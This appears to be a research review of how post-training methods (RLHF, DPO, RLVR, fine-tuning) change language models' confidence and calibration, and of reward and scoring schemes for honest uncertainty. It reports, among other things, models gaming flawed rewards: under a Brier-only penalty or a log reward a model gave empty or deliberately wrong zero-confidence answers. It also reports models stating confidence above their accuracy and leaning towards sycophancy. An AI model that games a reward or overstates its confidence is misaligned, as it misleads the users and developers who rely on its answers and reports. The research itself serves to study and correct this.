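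Repeating "California" fits a preference for familiar answers, but the answer is always right, so it can't be evidence of overconfidence. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall with one right answer per question, the technique raised average accuracy only from 31% to 33%. The paper doesn't compare confidence with accuracy on these questions, or count how often wrong answers name something famous. Its evidence for typicality bias is therefore mainly about creative and open-ended responses, and the idea that this bias also leads models to misname directors remains a hypothesis.

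*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an even more extreme concentration but doesn't link it to familiarity. On prompts for which every option should be equally likely, models returned the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the leading option was over a million times as probable as the alternative. The paper attributes this to post-training, but a preference for typical text is only one way post-training could cause it.

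Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, try to reverse this concentration of probability with further fine-tuning. Their method trains the model on correct answers and adjusts the loss to make its predictions on other questions as spread out as possible. Spreading out the probability would lower the model's confidence in a famous but wrong name, but only the training on correct answers could lead the model to choose another.

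### When raters and reward models prefer confident wording

A model can also learn to sound sure without changing its answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the datasets used in post-training and found that people were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Publicly available models tended not to express uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. When prompted to state their confidence, the models tended to be overconfident, and on average 47% of their confident responses were wrong. In experiments with human users, people relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not the wording signalled certainty.

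Raters can reasonably dislike hedging in a correct answer, because it only makes the answer less useful. Their dislike becomes a problem when it is equally strong for wrong answers. If 60% of raters prefer the unhedged version of a reply whether or not it is correct, and the two versions start out equally common, the optimum at β = 0.1 makes 98% of replies unhedged. The wording then gives no information about how likely a reply is to be wrong.

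Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models have the same bias. They used RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better response ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). To each response they added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and a prompt explaining the scale. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a language model whose probabilities imply rewards through the DPO formula.

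| Comparison | Which response counts | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected, no confidence scores | Rejected | 8% | 25% |
| Chosen with low confidence against rejected with high confidence | Rejected | 59% | 36% |
| Chosen response against itself | High confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Rejected response against itself | High confidence | 87% | 59% |

Each percentage is the share of pairs in which the response named in the second column received the higher reward. A reward model that encouraged calibration would favour high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. ArmoRM favoured high confidence on both, and the added line reversed many of its original judgements. The bias was much weaker in Tulu 2 DPO. The percentages leave out the size of the difference in reward, which determines how far training would shift a model's stated confidence.

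The bias is surprising because, as Leng and colleagues note, preference datasets generally contain no requests for confidence scores. Reward models must have learned it from something else, perhaps raters' dislike of hedging or an association between high numbers and good ratings. The researchers also compared language models before and after preference optimisation, using one pair for PPO and one for DPO. On common-sense questions, the optimised models gave mostly high confidence scores, while the earlier versions gave a wider range of scores.

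Later papers cite this explanation more than they test it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) mentions reward bias and preference collapse as possible reasons why post-trained models are worse calibrated than base models. Its experiments can't separate the effects of reward bias from those of preference collapse, because they compare base models with finished assistants, which have been through several kinds of training.

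Rewarding confident wording could also change the answers themselves. Suppose a reference model names the famous director in 60% of its replies, half of them unhedged, and the right director in the other 40%, a quarter of them unhedged. If raters care only about the wording and 60% prefer no hedge, the optimum at β = 0.1 raises the famous name from 60% to 74%, because a larger share of its replies were unhedged. Leng and colleagues compared confidence scores on identical answers, so their results can't be used to tell whether this happens.

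### Rewarding caution and correcting misconceptions

These effects are not inevitable, because their direction depends on what raters prefer. Suppose the reference model repeats a misconception 70% of the time and gives the truth the other 30%. If 60% of raters prefer the truth, the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives it 96% of the time. In this case, the amplification that can make a model overconfident corrects an error that next-token training would have preserved.

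Developers can also include confidence in the preference comparisons. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model to reward high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones, then used it in PPO. Compared with ordinary PPO, this reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE on school maths problems by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

A second method leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score during training:

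reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the response without its confidence statement, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence therefore raises the reward for responses that score above the average and lowers it for those that score below.

This formula pushes confidence in the right direction, but doesn't push it to match a probability. Suppose the average is 0, and a response has a 70% chance of scoring 1 and a 30% chance of scoring −1. The expected reward is 0.8 × s, which is highest when the model states 100%. Under the Brier score, the model would do best to state 70%. An answer can also score above the average without being correct.

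Correcting facts through preferences is harder for obscure subjects. A rater can look up who directed a film, but no preference dataset covers every film, so the reward model also scores answers that nobody has checked. Leng and colleagues note that developers typically build the reward model from the fine-tuned language model. The reward model may therefore lack the same facts, and score a familiar but wrong name as high as the correct one, or higher. Preference optimisation is therefore more likely to correct a well-known misconception than to recover the name of an obscure director.

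### How close real training comes to the optimum

These percentages describe an optimum that real models may never reach. The derivation assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one, but developers can stop training much earlier. If training covered half the distance to the optimum, measured in log-odds, a 60% preference at β = 0.1 would give 88% instead of 98%.

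The reward model may also understate how strongly raters prefer one response, especially if its training stopped early. Xiao and colleagues suggest that dividing its scores by a β below 1 can then bring them closer to the raters' true preferences, in which case a small β exaggerates the preferences less than the formula implies. The same β can therefore produce different amounts of sharpening with different reward models.

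Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping training early reduces the bias inherited from the reference model, but argue that it can't remove that bias because the training target is still biased. At β = 0.1, however, a model whose training stops early can keep more of its original frequencies than the optimal model would. In the misconception example, the true answer has a probability of 30% at the start, 76% halfway and 96% at the optimum. Stopping early limits the damage from misleading preferences, but it also limits how far good preferences can correct a frequent error.

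## How reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong marks affects confidence

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model receives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a familiar name or an assertive tone isn't rewarded by itself. But the reward doesn't depend on how sure the model was, so it gets the most reward by always giving its best guess.

### Why the marks favour certainty

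Suppose a model is asked many questions that look alike to it, and for each one it has three candidate answers with chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of being right. If it samples answers in those proportions, its expected mark is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345. If it always gives the first answer, its expected mark is 0.40, the highest of any mix. Repeated samples then always agree, so semantic confidence is 1 while accuracy is 0.40. Before reinforcement learning, the model's semantic confidence in that answer was 0.40, and it was calibrated.

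A penalty for moving away from the reference model would limit this. The first answer would end up at 60% with a penalty weight of β = 0.1 and at 99% with β = 0.01, according to the formula for preference optimisation with the expected mark as the reward. Some developers use no penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out, following other recent work.

A model that puts all its probability on correct responses scores 1 every time, even if it splits that probability between two of them. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore claim too much in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, where they offer a proof that any model with the best possible expected mark puts all its probability on a single correct response. Certainty about a correct response isn't overconfidence, but Ma and colleagues argue that a model that has become nearly certain on its training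 questions will also be nearly certain on similar new ones, even where its answer is wrong.

### Why abstaining never pays

Right-or-wrong marking discourages a model from answering "I don't know", because that response scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this marking, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

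"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used right-or-wrong marks and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates responses from 1 to 10. Even its rubric may rate an admission of ignorance below a fair response that contains invented facts.

Benchmarks affect confidence indirectly, because developers use them to choose between models and training methods, whereas RLVR uses the same kind of right-or-wrong mark directly as the reward. Kalai and colleagues (2026) give an example of how accuracy can mislead developers choosing between models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

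### Scoring with a confidence threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the prompt and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. An answer with a 40% chance of being right has these expected scores:

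| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 |

The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. The 2026 version gives the correct penalty, 3.

Several later evaluations use scores of this kind. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which deducts one point per error, for a threshold of 0.5. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes an index by Jackson and colleagues with the same penalty, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts four points, for a threshold of 0.8, in tests of systems that answer from retrieved documents. It doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, so it measures how readily they abstain by default. *I-CALM* (2026)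 gives the model 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, for a threshold of 0.7. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses threshold scoring for training as well as testing. Most of these are specialised tests, whereas Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to change.

A score can give credit for abstaining and still reward overstated confidence. *VB* (2026), a benchmark about what is visible in images, gives 0.25 for abstaining, 0 for a wrong answer, and a score equal to the model's stated confidence for a right answer. If the model answers, its expected score is its chance of being right multiplied by its stated confidence, so it maximizes its score by always stating 100%.

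Stating a threshold also helps only if the model applies it. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA questions with stated thresholds to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each scored below the zero it would have got by abstaining every time.

Smaller models may not follow the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability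 that their answer was right. A high abstention rate can therefore result from the wording of the prompt.

### What RLVR does to measured confidence

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to each problem, then makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. The model had already been post-trained, and it answered without its extended reasoning mode. During training, its average confidence, measured from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence came to vary less between responses.

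Its calibration error nevertheless fell. Averaged over five sets of competition and school maths problems, the results were:

| Model | Confidence readout | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | Token probability | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| After RLVR | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Before RLVR | Stated confidence | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| After RLVR | Stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

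Accuracy rose by 11 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank even as confidence approached 1. But stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and after training it was hardly better than chance. On code, however, AUROC rose on all three benchmarks and ECE fell on two.

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLVR damages calibration, mainly on the basis of another measure, positive calibration error, which counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. The token-probability figures are also hard to interpret. By the paper's formula, the error is a sum of some of the terms in ECE and so can't be larger than ECE, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. The researchers may have averaged over only the answers in the overconfident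 bins. In that case, those answers became more overconfident on average, while the model as a whole became less overconfident.

Damani and colleagues started from a true base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and asked for stated confidence. They trained it on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions lacked the necessary evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

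| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RLVR lowered calibration error on the task it trained, where accuracy rose by 23 points, and raised it on other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed. After RLVR, the model's accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.63 and its ECE was 0.37, exactly what it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC was 0.50. The same uniform confidence looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.09, only because the model answered about 90% of the questions correctly. Ordinary RLVR never scores stated confidence, so it did not train the model to vary it.

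### Rewards for honest confidence

The Brier term in the last row of the table is meant to teach this. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and Damani and colleagues give it the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(p − q), which is zero at q = p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true chance. Putting q = p into the formula gives p − p(1 − p) = p². The three answers in the first example therefore have expected rewards of 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, and the most probable answer still has the highest.

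The bonus for a right answer is essential because the Brier penalty alone favors deliberately wrong answers. Under that penalty, an honest report scores −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 for an answer with a 40% chance of being right, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 scores 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

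Adding a logarithmic score to the bonus has the same flaw for uncertain answers. The reward is then 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Honesty is still the best policy for any given answer, but the expected reward becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p):

| Chance of being right | Expected reward with Brier term | Expected reward with log term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
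| 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

When its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model earns a higher reward on average by giving an answer it knows is wrong than by making an honest attempt. A larger bonus for right answers lowers this threshold but can't remove it. With a bonus of 5 points, the threshold would be about 1.8%. The flaw therefore matters most on obscure questions, where every answer the model can think of is unlikely to be right.

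Damani and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial task in which the model predicts a random draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was unsure. With the log term, the model chose −1 nearly every time and got nothing right. With the Brier term, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the log version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, only slightly worse than the Brier version.

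The Brier reward can also be written as a weighted sum of threshold scores. Suppose that stating a confidence of q counts as answering in every test with a threshold below q and abstaining in the rest. If the test at threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), the weighted scores add up to 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the Brier reward. The model scores best on average by stating its true chance of being right, p, because it gains on average from each test with a threshold below p and loses from each one above it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves a general version of this result for other weights. Developers could therefore put more weight on high thresholds if errors are harmful.

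Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. Under this reward, the best choice between answering and abstaining depends only on whether the chance of being right is above or below one half, so the model isn't trained to distinguish 60% from 90%. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA when it was told to answer every question.

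Even the Brier reward calibrates only the confidence the model states. In the first example, the best policy is still to give the leading answer every time, with a stated confidence of 40%. The model's semantic confidence would be 100% because it always gives the same answer, so the two measures would disagree even in a perfectly trained model.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

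Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward lowers accuracy. If an overconfident model is more confident in its right responses than its wrong ones, training that makes right responses more common also raises its average confidence. A calibration reward lowers average confidence, so the two updates partly cancel each other out.

Their method, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The right-or-wrong mark changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and a second reward changes only those of the confidence tokens. That second reward is

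−|stated confidence − target|

where the target is a weighted average of the share of right responses in the group and the mark of the response itself.

Over the five maths benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the Brier reward. Ordinary RLVR reached 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, about one point more than the Brier reward. The gap was much larger on the 2024 AIME competition, where the Brier reward reached 32.8% and ordinary RLVR 40.0%, but that test has only 30 problems. Damani and colleagues found almost no difference in their maths experiments, with 72.7% accuracy for the Brier reward and 72.9% for ordinary RLVR.

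The proof that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, but DCPO scores confidence by its absolute difference from a target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of a group's responses are right, the model can't tell which, and the target gives equal weight to whether the response is right and to the group's share of right responses. The target is then 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. Since most responses are right, the model does best by always stating 85%. Using only the group's share as the target would make 70% the best report, but in practice that version had a higher ECE, at 0.209. The proof therefore doesn't explain DCPO's good results.

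### Training on the model's own confidence

Marking requires known answers, so some researchers use the model's confidence as the reward instead. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) generate ten responses to each question by starting from the ten most probable first tokens. They rank the responses by the gap in probability between the top two tokens, averaged over the answer. They then use preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the more confident responses.

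Training on right-or-wrong marks had mixed effects on calibration. With PPO, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.251 to 0.196 for Phi-2 on common-sense questions and from 0.161 to 0.051 for Gemma 2 2B on school science. On two sets of maths problems, Gemma's ECE rose very slightly. With DPO, ECE rose in most of the tests, in one case to 0.309 for Phi-2.

The method clearly risks reinforcing popular errors. If a model assigns higher confidence to a famous director's name than to the correct one, the response with the famous name ranks higher and training reinforces it. Van Niekerk and colleagues acknowledge that their method may strengthen confident errors that come from gaps in the pretraining data. They tested it only on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, so the size of this effect on names and dates is unknown.

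### Popular errors and rare facts

Right-or-wrong marks can correct a popular error directly, but only on questions in the training set. Suppose one of those questions is who directed the obscure film, and the model gives the famous director a probability of 40% and the right one 30%. Most groups of responses will contain both names. Responses with the right name get a mark of 1 and those with the famous name get 0, so training makes the right name more probable than the famous one.

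This correction works only if the model sometimes produces the right name. If the right director has a 1% chance in each response, he will appear in about 8% of groups of eight, the size that Ma and colleagues used, and about 27% of groups of 32, the size that Damani and colleagues used. In all other groups, every response scores 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO. The facts that a model is least likely to produce are therefore the hardest to teach this way.

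For films outside the training set, the model can apply only general patterns it learned from other questions. If famous names were right more often than the alternatives on similar training questions, the marks would reward giving a famous name every time. Frequency would then make the famous name slightly more probable at first, and RLVR would raise that probability to near-certainty. A Brier term wouldn't change the answer, because the famous name would still be the best guess, but it could teach the model to state low confidence in it.

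The closest test of this is Damani and colleagues' evaluation on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and TriviaQA, on which the same models did much better:

| Training | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: ECE | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 0.81 | 57.8% | 0.37 |
| RLVR | 12.4% | 0.88 | 62.2% | 0.38 |
| RLVR with a Brier term | 12.1% | 0.34 | 60.8% | 0.06 |

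Training on HotpotQA with the Brier term greatly reduced overconfidence on obscure facts, although HotpotQA supplies its evidence in the prompt and requires little recall. The training didn't add any knowledge, and a large error remained. The model was also worse at recognising which of its answers were right on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, than on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.60 compared with 0.73).

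Low calibration error on rare facts can also be an accident. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict when the RLVR model was right. The classifier's ECE was 0.06 on SimpleQA but 0.37 on TriviaQA, as one would expect if it gave low confidence to nearly everything.

Moon found a similar problem when moving between question sets. He had a program outside the model decide whether to answer by comparing the model's recalibrated probability that its answer was true with the threshold. When he fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA questions spread evenly from obscure to famous subjects, this method scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain". Confidence training on well-known facts may therefore transfer poorly to obscure ones. None of these comparisons groups wrong answers by how famous they are, so they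 don't show whether honest-confidence rewards lower confidence in popular errors more than in other errors.

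## Calibration before and after post-training

Preference optimisation and RLVR both push a model towards greater certainty. To test how this affects calibration, researchers give the base model and its post-trained version the same questions. The post-trained version is usually more confident. Its calibration is often worse, but it can also be better, because some base models are underconfident.

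### The first comparisons

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) mainly covers base models but includes a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. That model looked very miscalibrated, but adjusting its probabilities with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem.

OpenAI reported a similar change for GPT-4 in 2023. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base model had an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model 0.074. Later papers often cite this result as evidence that post-training harms calibration. The increase is about tenfold, but an average gap of seven percentage points between confidence and accuracy is smaller than many gaps researchers have since measured in other models.

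Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They then tested whether stated confidence was any better in five assistants. They compared it with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, which is a form of semantic confidence, although the paper calls it the model's conditional probability. These are the ECEs on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science exam questions (SciQ):

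| Model | TriviaQA: sampled | TriviaQA: stated, one guess | SciQ: sampled | SciQ: stated, one guess | SciQ: stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

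On trivia questions, having models state a probability for a single guess at least halved the calibration error in three of the five models. On science questions, it helped much less, and it made both Claude models' calibration worse. The large gains on science came from asking for four guesses with a probability for each, which suggests that considering alternatives matters more than stating a number.

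These results show that an assistant can state sensible doubts about an answer even when it gives that answer almost every time. Tian and colleagues didn't ask any base model to state its confidence, so their results don't show how post-training affected stated confidence.

### Sampled answers from base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran a far larger comparison, with more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose factual questions were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each prompt included five examples to get the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after reasoning step by step. The researchers drew 50 responses per question and measured semantic confidence.

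| Version | Style of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Word or sentence | Nearly always well calibrated, on all four sets |
| Base | Step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident on both sets of maths problems |
| Post-trained | Word or sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained | Step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident on school maths, overconfident on competition maths |

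The same base models were calibrated on maths when they answered at once but not when they reasoned first. This fits the theory that a model is calibrated only if it can predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing.

The underconfidence arises because accuracy is measured by majority vote, while confidence is the share of attempts that agree with the winning answer. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer to a problem in 30 of its 50 attempts and gives different wrong answers in the other 20. The right answer wins the vote with a semantic confidence of 60%. If the same thing happens on every problem, the model's majority-vote accuracy is 100%, so it looks underconfident by 40 percentage points. But a user who asks each question only once will get the right answer 60% of the time, so a confidence of 60% is correct for that user.

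Bigger or more accurate base models were no better calibrated than small ones when they answered directly. Among the overconfident models, accuracy mattered mainly because it limits how large the calibration error can be. A model that is certain of every answer has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so the error is 90 percentage points on questions it gets right 10% of the time and 20 points on questions it gets right 80% of the time.

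### Which stage of post-training causes the change

The 650 evaluations cover models with many different post-training recipes. To compare the stages, Nakkiran and colleagues also tested three versions of one model: Mistral 7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated, as their theory predicts. This comparison covers only one family of 7-billion-parameter models.

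*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), an earlier study by Zhu, Xu and colleagues, found almost the reverse. Fine-tuning a model on Alpaca, a set of instructions with replies, made its calibration significantly worse, and three epochs of RLHF afterwards did little additional harm. The study also found that synthetic data with an unrepresentative distribution did more damage.

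The two findings are compatible, because SFT promotes calibration only on the data it uses, and a model tuned on a narrow or heavily repeated set of instructions may be poorly calibrated on other questions. RLHF may also distort calibration less in a model that is already overconfident.

Xie and colleagues compared SFT, GRPO and DPO on identical data. They applied each method to a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that had already been through reinforcement learning. SFT cut average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable.

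However, the training data covered all seven test tasks, including the task of judging whether the model's own answers were right. SFT could therefore teach the model directly how often it was right on such questions. The experiment shows that supervised training can restore calibration after reinforcement learning, but ordinary instruction data might not. The choice of training text also affected accuracy. Training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

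*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined fine-tuning for three tasks (English-to-Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension and school maths), using six models and 12 confidence measures. It uses "calibration" to mean a ranking score, which is 1 if discarding the least confident outputs removes the worst ones first and 0 if it does no better than discarding at random. Fine-tuning made this score worse in 112 of the 216 configurations (43 significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly). The score measures discrimination, so a model could improve on it while becoming more overconfident.

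The nearly even split may also be an artefact. Two of the 12 measures are average token probability and average token entropy. High entropy means low confidence, so the two scores should move together once entropy is reversed. Instead, they moved by almost opposite amounts in all 18 combinations of model and task, such as +0.626 and −0.638 for one model on reading comprehension. If entropy and similar measures were left unreversed, every real improvement would also appear as a deterioration. Average token probability improved in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five declines were on maths.

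Most of the change also came early. Before fine-tuning, some of these models weren't really doing the task, so their confidence meant little. Between the first and last epochs, calibration became significantly worse in only two of the 216 configurations.

### The same models with different readouts

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked whether the training itself causes miscalibration or whether the chat format does, meaning the markers that divide a conversation into the user's and the assistant's turns. They gave MMLU questions to six pairs of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and read the probabilities of the four option letters. Averaged over the six pairs, the results were:

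| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

All six models became worse calibrated after post-training, but by very different amounts. With the chat format, the ECE of the larger Llama rose from 0.057 to 0.109, and that of the smaller Gemma rose from 0.062 to 0.421. Most of the increase in ECE also appeared without the chat format, so it comes from post-training.

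Instruction tuning has a less consistent effect on the calibration of stated confidence. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice tests. When they measured confidence by the likelihood of the chosen answer, ECE rose after instruction tuning in all nine comparisons. Mistral's ECE on MMLU rose from 0.012 to 0.223. When they asked the models to state a probability, ECE fell in six comparisons and rose in three.

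Stated confidence itself rose in all nine. Three of the comparisons show why the effect on calibration differed:

| Model and test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2% to 82.5% | 27.4% to 39.0% | 0.591 to 0.470 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2% to 82.2% | 49.2% to 90.4% | 0.330 to 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 64.1% to 68.4% | 48.2% to 91.8% | 0.166 to 0.237 |

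The base version of Llama stated a confidence of about 50% on both MMLU and ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions. Instruction tuning raised this to about 90% on both, which was nearly right for ARC-Easy and far too high for MMLU. Calibration improved on ARC-Easy because the new default level happened to suit that test, so the improvement is no evidence that Llama had learned to assess its answers.

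Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence also became worse calibrated after post-training. Average ECE rose from 0.39 to 0.61 when models gave percentages. But they asked each model about all four options in turn, three of which were wrong, so their test penalises a model for agreeing with wrong suggestions. A model that expresses 90% confidence in every option has an ECE of 0.65 on this test. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, which is closer to what a user sees.

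Proskurina and colleagues also had the models write five explanations for each chosen answer. In all nine comparisons, the explanations resembled each other more after instruction tuning, even though the share of distinct word pairs within them sometimes rose. On CommonsenseQA, they were still more similar when the researchers compared only explanations of equal length for the same answer. Counting repeated responses from a post-trained model as independent may therefore overstate the evidence they provide. But similarly worded explanations can reach different conclusions, and greater certainty about the answer didn't always come with less varied explanations.

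### More confidence in its own answers

A post-trained model's confidence also depends on whose turn the answer appears in. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model an option either as the assistant's own reply or inside the user's message, and then asked for its confidence. On average, the models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of "True", 18.1 when the model wrote a percentage, and 26.8 when it used a phrase such as "very high". For written percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama to 35.4 for the larger Qwen.

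In this experiment, the model's preference for its own answers was stronger than any tendency to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that RLHF can make models more sycophantic, which should raise their confidence in answers that come from the user.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. This lowered ECE by 0.098 to 0.261 on average, depending on the readout. The improvement is partly due to the test, in which the models were far too confident in the wrong options, so anything that lowered their confidence would have helped. The same change would worsen the calibration of a model that was already underconfident.

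### Why some studies find base models worse

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found instead that post-training improved calibration in Qwen3. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, including base and post-trained versions of Qwen3. The post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC at every size, whether confidence came from token probabilities, a number the model wrote or the hedging in its response. Qwen3 is also one of the families in which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training greatly increased ECE.

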